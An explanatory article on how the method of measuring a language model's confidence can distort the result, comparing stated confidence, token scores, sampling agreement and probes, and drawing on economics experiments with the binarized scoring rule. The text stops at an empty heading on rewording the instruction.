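# How the method of measuring a language model's confidence can distort the result

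## What does it mean to measure a model's confidence?

A language model's confidence is a number or phrase meant to show how far to trust its answer. Developers use it to decide when a system should answer, decline, or hand the question to a person. Researchers commonly measure it in four ways: they ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, observe that researchers frequently treat these signals as interchangeable, yet the signals often disagree on the same questions. Some of the disagreement arises because measuring confidence can distort the result and can even change the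 uncertainty being measured. Economists have a similar problem when they ask people about their beliefs.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a plain account of the steps. The model first turns each input token into a long list of numbers, a vector. A stack of processing blocks, or layers, then revises these vectors one block after another, so that the vector for each token comes to carry information about the text around it. The vectors inside the stack are the model's hidden states. From the final ones the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and it converts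 the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$, the temperature, is a setting the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first token gets a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5, and 0.51 at 2, although nothing inside the model has changed.

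To write text, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This random selection is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This second stage matters a lot for confidence. A base model's probabilities imitate how often one piece of text follows another, whereas reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earned the most reward, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

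### The four measures

*Stated confidence* is what the model gives when asked how confident it is: a percentage, a verbal label such as "likely", or a choice between answering and passing. The request can come with the question or after the model has answered; *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tried both. The method requires only the model's text and uses a few extra tokens. But the model generates the figure by sampling, as it does all its text, so a model that answered "95%" might have given a different figure. This is Keeling and Street's first objection to treating the figure as a direct report of anything.

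A *token score* is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the largest. For longer answers, one could multiply the token probabilities, but the product shrinks with every added token. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) therefore averages the logarithms of the probabilities and takes the exponential of the average. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the product is 0.29, while this method gives a score of 0.66. In a variant that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), the model is given a proposed answer and the options "true" and "false", and the score is the probability it assigns to "true". All these probabilities depend on the text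 before the scored tokens, which is called the scoring context.

*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning. The count has to go by meaning, because wording varies freely: Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A related figure, semantic entropy, takes in the whole spread of answers. If $P_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$, it is

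$$H = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

which is zero when all the answers agree. Seven answers with one meaning and three with another give 0.61. Seven with one meaning and three that all differ give 0.94, though the sampling agreement is 0.7 either way.

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something about the answer from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

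$$s = \sigma(v \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $v$ on questions whose outcome they already know. The meaning of the output depends on that outcome, and researchers use the word "confidence" loosely. Tran fits the weights to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, using hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. Ghosh and colleagues use a single hidden state from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, and train the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers will vary more than is typical for that kind of question. Such a probe could predict this variation perfectly without indicating whether the answers are right.

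### Three quantities with one name

"Confidence" can mean at least three things: the probability that an answer is correct, the probability that the model would give that answer, or the model's readiness to stand by it.

How often a model gives an answer can be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct when a question has several right answers. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) includes a test question that asks GPT-3 for any prime number below 208. A model that knows the 46 possible answers can spread its responses across all of them, giving each a low probability, and always be right. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception repeats the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of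 Its Uncertainty?*, asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, because the office changed hands that July. The answers disagree because "in 1920" is vague, and clarifying the question may remove the disagreement.

The main evidence for treating readiness as a separate quantity is an experiment by Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, with no advance notice, it had to choose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". In four instruction-tuned models, stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token scores mostly predicted the two about equally well. However, if a model simply withholds every answer whose stated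 confidence falls below some cut-off, stated confidence will predict the choice very well even if it carries information only about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the token score. The remainder still predicted the choice but predicted correctness at little better than chance, which is hard to explain if stated confidence carries information only about correctness.

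The four measures can differ widely even when each works as intended. In an invented example, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". When the user asks how sure it is, the model says 95%. The token score is 0.62. Of ten repeated answers, seven name Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne. A probe trained to predict correctness outputs 0.71.

Suppose that the model puts a probability of 0.62 on the bare word "Canberra" and another 0.08 on replies such as "The capital is Canberra". The token score covers only the wording that the model produced. The repeated answers reflect the meaning, whose total probability is 0.70. Both readings are right. (Ten draws are also rather few. With a true share of 0.70, only about 70% of such runs would contain six, seven or eight Canberras.)

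The probe's 0.71 is nearly the same number, but by coincidence, because it concerns the model's record on other questions. If the probe is well calibrated, the model gets about 71% of its answers right when the probe outputs about 0.71. The stated 95% could also be a sound estimate of correctness, because each of these probabilities describes a group of questions. The model may be right on 95% of the questions for which it states 95% and on 71% of those for which the probe outputs 0.71, and this question may belong to both groups. Alternatively, the 95% may have little to do with correctness and instead reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, meaning that it would keep 95% of such answers if given the chance to withdraw them.

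These figures may not reveal what a model believes. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, that the existence of such states is plausible but unproven, and that the usual methods might fail to track them even if they exist. One of their reasons is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence attaches to a proposition. Researchers can add together the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure", but it is unclear how they should count the probability of "probably". Keeling and Street also don't think probes settle the question, because a probe that predicts truth from hidden states shows that the information is present, but not whether it functions in the model as a belief. Researchers can study measurement without resolving this, and a model's "belief"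 here means only what its outputs and internal states show.

### How a measurement can fail

Real measurements are often faulty, in more than one way. One kind of fault, *misreport*, is a wrong figure for an uncertainty that the measurement hasn't changed, like the reading of a bathroom scale that is two kilos too high. Terranova and colleagues found that models favour percentages in multiples of five, which hides any finer differences there may have been. Temperature is a clearer example. In the three-token vocabulary above, the same logits give the leading token 67% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the natural one for measuring confidence. They say much the same about the rule for drawing tokens, since a rule that discards all but the most likely tokens can produce nearly identical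 samples from a model whose probabilities are widely spread.

*Reactivity* is a change that the measurement itself causes in the model's answer or internal state. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea while measuring its temperature. Everything in a language model's prompt can affect everything the model computes afterwards, so a request for a confidence figure can affect the answer if the request comes first. Terranova and colleagues report a hint of this. The probabilities of the option letters matched the models' accuracy much less closely when the prompt also asked for a hedged reply. However, that prompt also contained five worked examples, which may have caused the difference. A request that comes after the answer cannot affect that answer, though it may still affect later hidden states and any revision.

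A model may misreport its confidence, or the request to report it may change that confidence (reactivity). Telling the two apart requires a second measurement that the first could not have affected, such as a hidden state recorded before the request arrives. The recording must also stop at the right time. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording after the model had begun to write, so the states it treated as pre-answer contained traces of the output. They fixed the software and added an automatic check.

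A measurement can also be accurate but capture a different quantity from the one intended. Ghosh and colleagues warn that because their probe predicts scatter among answers, the layer at which it begins to succeed is not the layer at which the model "knows it is right". Tran argues more generally that if two measures taken on the same conversation respond to different things the user does, they cannot both be estimates of one underlying confidence. Such a difference is better evidence than simple disagreement between the measures, which noise alone could produce. Tran's conclusion is perhaps a little too strong, since one measure might estimate that confidence with something else mixed in, but even then the two would not be interchangeable. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies a narrower criterion and rejects a response format because the replies depended on the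 order of a list, which should have made no difference.

### How researchers score a confidence measure

Whatever a measure captures, researchers usually judge it against correctness, which they can check. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin:

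$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple reading, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer $i$ has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer $j$, with ties counting half:

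$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j)$$

Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. One confidence measure outputs 0.6 for every answer. Another outputs 0.9 for five of the right answers, and 0.5 for the sixth right answer and the four wrong ones.

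| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Either 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The second measure's ECE is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.3, or 0.2. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the measure gives the right answer higher confidence in 20 and equal confidence in 4. Counting each tie as half gives 22 out of 24. The squared errors are 0.01 for five answers and 0.25 for the other five, an average of 0.13.

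Judged by ECE alone, the useless measure is better. A constant equal to the average accuracy is always perfectly calibrated, but it cannot show anyone which answers to distrust. The second measure is easy to repair. Replacing 0.9 with 1.0 and 0.5 with 0.2 lowers its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.08, while its AUROC stays the same because the ranking does not change. Ghosh and colleagues separate these effects with a formula from weather forecasting, which expresses the Brier score as calibration error, minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between the bins), plus a term fixed by the overall accuracy. This gives 0.05 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.13 for the second measure before the repair and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the constant.

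ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On the same 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

### Early work

Studies differ on whether a language model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities, and the models in the earliest studies are long out of date. In May 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each labelled with the model's actual accuracy on that type of problem. To their knowledge, it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. On unfamiliar questions with several right answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token score, though the token score did better on multiplication and division. Two months later Kadavath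 and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also found that RLHF upset the calibration and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that models with RLHF, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, typically stated confidences that were better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the probabilities. Because token probabilities were unavailable for most of those models, the team estimated them from ten samples per question, so it was really comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. In 2026 Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions and found that token scores were the best calibrated and stated percentages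 the worst. In a smaller test with free-form answers, verbal hedges did better than token scores, with an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54, though both were poor.

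## What do experiments on people show about biased belief reports?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey raised the worry that measuring a belief might disturb it in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). The traditional way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to propose a bet and see what odds the person will accept. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact. Some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and an extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, so the odds can be a poor guide to the belief. Proposing a bet to someone may also "inevitably alter his state of opinion", Ramsey wrote, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric field can change the field.

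A dislike of gambling can make people misreport what they believe when they are asked to bet on it. If the bet changes the belief itself, the effect is called reactivity. Experimental economists have better evidence on misreporting than on reactivity because they can tell people a probability and check whether those people report the same number.

### A payment that rewards the truth

Economists often pay people for accurate reports, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose someone believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, reports a probability $q$, and receives $q$ dollars if the event occurs and $1-q$ dollars if it doesn't. The expected payment is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$, so the best report is 1. The quadratic scoring rule fixes this by paying one dollar minus the squared error of the report (the Brier score of a single forecast). However, a truthful report is then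 best only for people who care solely about their average winnings. People who dislike risk do better by reporting a probability closer to 0.5, which makes the two possible payments more alike.

The binarized scoring rule fixes the prize, at $8 for example, and lets the report affect only the probability of winning it, so attitudes to risk should no longer matter. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed the method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, though Healy (2026), in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea of paying in probabilities to the statistician Leonard Savage and others decades earlier. Someone who reports $q$ wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event occurs and $1-q^2$ if it does not. The experimenter can produce these odds by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event occurs, the participant wins unless both numbers are above $q$, which happens with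 probability $(1-q)^2$. If it does not occur, the participant wins unless both are below $q$, which happens with probability $q^2$.

For a person whose true belief is $p$, the overall chance of winning is

$$W(q) = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2]$$

and its slope is

$$W'(q) = 2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q)$$

The slope is positive while the report is below the true belief and negative once it is above, so the chance peaks at $q = p$. Multiplying out the brackets also gives the price of a false report:

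$$W(q) = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report. A report that is off by ten points costs one percentage point of the chance to win, or eight cents on average when the prize is $8. For a true belief of 0.8 that a red urn, and not a blue one, is in play, the figures are:

| Report | Chance if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
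| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the middle columns, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of the prize by five points in the likely case and raises it by fifteen in the unlikely one. This trade is tempting, and only someone who weights the two cases by their probabilities will see that it is a bad one. A different formula would not remove the temptation, because Healy shows that every smooth rule that makes the truth the best report has to offer this trade. When the true belief in red is 0.8, red is four times as likely as blue, so a small move from 0.8 toward the centre must raise the chance of the prize in the blue case four times as fast as it lowers it in the red case. Designers also cannot simply penalise errors more heavily. Healy proves that any other rule that rewards reports with chances of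 a prize penalises small errors less than this one does at some belief.

### Asking for a number people already know

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on beliefs that the researchers had supplied. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%) that the red one was in play. They then reported that chance with a slider. The truthful report was therefore the number on their screen, which economists call the prior because it comes before any further evidence. Each student made one such report in each of ten rounds. About 60 students took part in each version, or treatment, of the experiment.

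The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning $8. Five groups differed in what else they knew about the payment. The full-information group heard how the rule worked, saw how their chance of winning under each urn changed as they moved the slider, and learned after each round what chance they had earned. A second group had all of this plus a calculator that combined the two chances into one overall figure. A third group got no figures. A fourth heard a description of the rule, including the two random numbers, but saw no figures for their chances. The fifth, the feedback group, started with no figures but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned.

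The table gives the share of false reports, meaning those that differed from the known prior by any amount. The last two columns cover only priors other than 50% and give the share of all reports that erred toward the centre (up to and including 50%) or toward the nearer extreme (0 or 100%).

| Treatment | All priors | Prior of 50% | Other priors | Toward centre | Toward nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
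| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator added | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

Information about the payment roughly doubled the number of false reports, although it should have encouraged truthful ones. Few were misclicks, since the average false report with full information was off by 17 percentage points. Only 15% of the students with full information reported the prior correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those given no figures. The information made almost no difference when the prior was 50%. At the other priors, it raised the rate of false reports by about 32 percentage points, and more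 than two-thirds of that increase came from reports that moved toward the centre.

In the feedback treatment, the same students became less truthful as they learned what their reports earned. By the last two rounds, reports erred toward the nearer extreme about three times as often as toward the centre, which fits poorly with Danz and colleagues' view that the treatment is further evidence of bias toward the centre. One possible reason is that students saw only the chance of winning for the urn actually in play. Someone who reported 80%, then learned that the urn was red and the chance of winning was 96%, might conclude that a higher report would have earned more. The treatment therefore also suggests that the direction of the error depends on which payments people see.

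After reporting the prior, students made two harder guesses, revising their estimate each time they saw a ball from the urn in play. Nobody can be sure what a student believed at this stage, since most people do such calculations badly. But when the correct answer was neither near 50% nor near certainty, students with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without figures.

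To test whether the payments alone could produce the pattern, Danz and colleagues removed the belief question. They asked 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same odds as the scoring rule. A random draw would decide which ticket counted. Participants chose twice, knowing that the red ticket had a 20% chance of being drawn in one choice and a 30% chance in the other. Most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. At 20%, half chose a pair closer to the centre, while a fifth erred toward the nearer extreme. This comparison is a little unfair as a test of the rule, because nobody had told these participants that a best choice existed. But it shows that people can favour options nearer the middle without reporting any belief, so the bias need not involve a change in belief.

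### Complexity, hedging or flat incentives?

Flat incentives alone cannot explain the direction of the bias. When the true belief is 0.8, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 reduce the expected payoff equally, so people who are indifferent to small losses should err in both directions. But the small losses do explain why some other influence might easily sway people's reports.

Hedging is one possible explanation for the misreports. A student who hedges knowingly accepts a lower overall chance of the prize so that the chance depends less on which urn is in play. Some students described doing this, and one explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn was in play. When the prior is 80%, reporting 50% instead lowers the overall chance of the prize by nine percentage points, an average loss of 72 cents. The experimenters measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found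 that they did not predict who misreported. This is evidence against ordinary risk aversion, but not against every kind of hedging.

Alternatively, people may want the best overall chance but fail to work it out. The calculator helps to separate the two explanations, because people who hedge deliberately have no reason to stop when they see the overall chance. With the calculator, false reports no longer tended toward the centre. The tendency therefore probably arose in good part because people failed to combine the two chances, although reports still shifted toward the centre about three times as often as in the group without figures.

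Danz and colleagues use these rates to roughly break down the misreporting for priors other than 50%. The group without figures misreported 20.3% of the time, which is 38% of the full-information rate. The researchers attribute this share to the task itself, for example to confusion. The calculator removed another 25%, and they attribute the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. This breakdown is uncertain because the calculator's effect at these priors narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The calculator also helped mainly the students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. Other students may still have failed to combine the chances, in which case 25% is too low.

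The bias came from figures that showed a tempting trade between the two cases, and these results don't show that complexity in general biases reports. The calculator made the screen more complicated, yet reports became, if anything, more accurate. A verbal description of the rule, with its two random numbers, is also complicated, but false reports were only slightly more common with it than with no description, and chance could easily explain the difference.

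### How a biased report can change a conclusion

In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund reported that men chose to compete in tournaments more often than women who performed equally well, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the gap. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants added two-digit numbers for two minutes, first for 50 cents a sum and then in a tournament that paid the best of four people $2 a sum. They chose between the two schemes for a third round. At the end they reported how likely they were to have ranked first, second, third or fourth, and the binarized rule set their payment for these reports. About half of them saw the figures used to calculate that payment.

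Without the figures, the original result replicated. Men put the chance that they had come first 15 points higher than women with the same performance, and controlling for confidence cut the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 26 points to 15. With the figures, the confidence gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gap in tournament choice was 36 points before controlling for confidence and 38 after. A researcher who had only the data collected with the figures would have concluded that confidence had nothing to do with women's reluctance to compete.

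Bias toward the centre would produce errors of this kind. If everyone's report moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the true belief to some central value, a true gap of $\delta$ between two groups shrinks to $(1-\alpha)\delta$. The size of the change is harder to explain. In the urn experiment, Danz and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.15 for priors of 30 and 70% and 0.29 for priors of 20 and 80%. Even the larger figure would reduce a 15-point gap only to about 10 points, not to the observed 4. The bias may be stronger for private beliefs than for known priors, but chance could also plausibly explain the difference. Each half of the study had only about 70 people, and the standard errors imply that the 11-point difference between the two gaps is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The study shows how a biased measurement can reverse a conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that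 this happened here.

### Later evidence

Hossain and Okui had found in their experiments that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. The Pittsburgh results don't contradict this, because the better of two rules can still bias reports. Danz and colleagues also ran the quadratic rule online, where false reports at priors other than 50% were again more common with the figures (39.2%) than without them (25.6%).

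Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias toward the centre. Their reanalysis checks the statistics but cannot show whether other people would behave the same way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider experimental literature in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. Their review is not independent either, because they also wrote the original study.

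In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared the binarized rule with asking people without paying them for accuracy, and with a payment method in which a person in effect chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery with known odds. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid questions did. The bet-or-lottery method also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both took participants more time and effort than unpaid questions. Skill with probabilities reduced errors under the bet-or-lottery method but not under the binarized rule. The binarized rule performed poorly at every level of skill, according to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the study. This seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh finding that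 a calculator helped the more reflective students, though reflectiveness is not the same as numeracy and the online participants may have had less help. Unpaid answers do tend to be noisier and to include more default answers such as 50%, as Healy and Kagel note in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*.

Healy and Kagel's experiment is the main evidence on the other side. They put people in pairs who had to agree on a report through a chat window, then read the chats for signs that a pair believed one number and submitted another. They also had people answer alone. They compared the binarized rule, a version without payment details, and a price list, on which people choose row by row between a bet on the event and a lottery with a steadily rising chance of the same prize. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 97% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly reported 60%, against 92%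 of those without payment details. For a coin toss, 85% were correct under the binarized rule and 94% without payment details. The chats contained little sign of deliberate misreporting. Healy and Kagel's slides and Healy's later lecture slides give different counts of the pairs who departed from a stated belief under the binarized rule (eight versus one), but either is a small share of about 60 pairs.

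Healy and Kagel also tried the rule that rewards exaggeration, under which anyone who thinks red is more likely than not should report 100%, but 90% of individuals and all the pairs reported 60% for the marbles. Many people seem to report what they think with little regard for the payment. If so, the Pittsburgh students' response to the figures needs a special explanation, and Healy and Kagel suggest the interface. The Pittsburgh screen had a clickable slider, which makes exact answers harder to enter, and may have displayed the true probability in type that was too small. They later ran an online version with typed answers and other changes, and concluded that the interface affects the results. They ask readers not to call this a failure to replicate, because so much else differed.

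The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Healy and Kagel's easy probability questions had true answers of 50% and 60%, where a pull toward the centre could have little or no effect, whereas the Pittsburgh bias appeared at 20, 30, 70 and 80%. At 50%, the Pittsburgh students misreported about a quarter of the time whether or not they saw the figures. The interface could explain that part of the difference between the laboratories. An awkward slider cannot by itself explain why the figures mattered so much at the other priors, since all the Pittsburgh groups used one, but it might have made students more easily distracted by the payments.

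Healy and Kagel also raise a general problem with known priors. A question can look like a trick when its answer is already on the screen, so a false report may reflect suspicion or confusion. This is a fair objection to treating any single rate of false reports as a rate of dishonesty, but a weaker objection to comparing groups who all answered the same odd question.

### When asking changes the behaviour

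Evidence of reactivity is more mixed, and the direction of the effect varies even within one type of game. Experimenters usually test for it by comparing people who state their beliefs during a game with people who only play. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. According to Healy's survey of the literature, Rachel Croson (2000) found that people contributed less when they had to state beliefs, while Simon Gächter and Elke Renner (2010) found that they contributed more. In some settings the question may draw people's attention to what they gain by keeping their money, and in others to the group.

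Healy lists several other experiments in which asking made no difference to play. One of them, by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008), used fourteen games with three moves for each player. Asking for beliefs didn't change the moves, yet the beliefs that would explain those moves differed from the beliefs that players stated. A measurement can evidently leave behaviour alone and still give a poor account of what lies behind it. (Whether a language model's choices fit its stated confidence is a separate matter.)

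When stating beliefs does change how people behave, the effect can be narrow. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Score Your Beliefs* describes an experiment in which two players repeatedly tried to outguess each other. Stating beliefs under a scoring rule changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were strongly lopsided. Another way of asking had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the scoring rule prompted early thinking that could substitute for experience. If they are right, asking for beliefs in this way improved them, and an experimenter would have measured the improved beliefs accurately but learned little about what people believe when nobody asks.

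Payment can also link a belief to a decision without changing the belief. Someone who is paid for both playing a game and predicting the other player's move can use one payment to insure against losing the other, for instance by cooperating while predicting betrayal. Mariana Blanco and colleagues (2010) looked for this behavior in a game where one player moves first and the other then cooperates or defects. According to Healy, they found no problem.

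Psychologists have asked whether rating one's confidence affects performance on a task. William Petrusic and Joseph Baranski (2003) found that people took longer to make simple comparisons when they also had to rate their confidence. On a test of abstract reasoning, Kit Double and Damian Birney (2017) found that the ratings tended to help people who were already confident in their ability and to harm those who were not. The average effect across both groups could therefore understate the effect on each. People gave the ratings after answering, but people who expect to give one can approach the question differently from the start.

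## How much does stated confidence depend on how it is requested?

A language model's confidence in its own answer can't be checked against a known prior, as the Pittsburgh students' reports could. Researchers can still ask a model for its confidence in the same answers in several ways and compare the results. If two methods rank the answers very differently by confidence, at least one measures the model's uncertainty poorly, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

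### Percentages, labels and passes

Ghosh and colleagues ran this test on five models from the Qwen2.5 family, four instruction-tuned and one base. The models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The questions came from six tiers of 500 each, giving 15,000 combinations of model and question. Three tiers tested factual knowledge, with questions about popular subjects, questions about obscure ones, and a set of deliberately difficult short questions. The other three tested reasoning, with school arithmetic, easier competition problems and harder ones. Before running the test, the team wrote down five hypotheses and the results that would count as success, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the data.

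One hypothesis Ghosh and colleagues tested was that a model's stated confidence stays consistent across response formats. They asked for it as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing. They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of formats. It is 1 if the questions fall in the same order of confidence under both formats, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the hypothesis to hold, they had required a correlation of at least 0.60 for every pair.

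| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.126 |
| Percentage and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of the 15,000 percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so most were too similar to rank anything. The models' accuracy did not justify such high confidence. Only 28% of the answers were correct on the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their measures.

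Clustering near the top lowers a correlation because small accidental differences then decide the order. Suppose that two formats both pick up the same real differences in confidence between questions, with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and that each adds its own random error, with a standard deviation of $n$ points. The ordinary correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

If the real differences between questions are 20 points and the errors are 5, the correlation is 0.94. If the real differences shrink to 3 points and the errors stay the same, it falls to 0.26. It falls because the questions are now nearly tied, not because either format has become less precise. Rank correlations behave much the same way.

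Coarse formats also limit how high a correlation can go. In the answer-or-pass format, a model with confidence $p$ expects $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. It should therefore answer at both 70% and 99% confidence, and its choice doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a model ranks the questions the same way in both formats, states one high figure for 87.5% of them and one lower figure for the rest, and passes on the lowest-ranked 27%. The correlation between its stated confidence and its choices would be only 0.62, barely enough to meet the requirement.

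The required 0.60 was therefore hard for the percentages to reach, but −0.069 is far below it. Clustered percentages also cannot explain the low correlation between labels and passes, although labels can cluster too, as they did for the base model, which used almost only "certain" and "no idea". A single figure for all five models may also mislead, since a weak model that always states 95% and often passes would lower the correlation even if each model were internally consistent. Still, clustered percentages are of little use to a developer, because percentages that are nearly all above 90 are little better than a constant. These models also passed on about a quarter of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

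### Rewording the instruction

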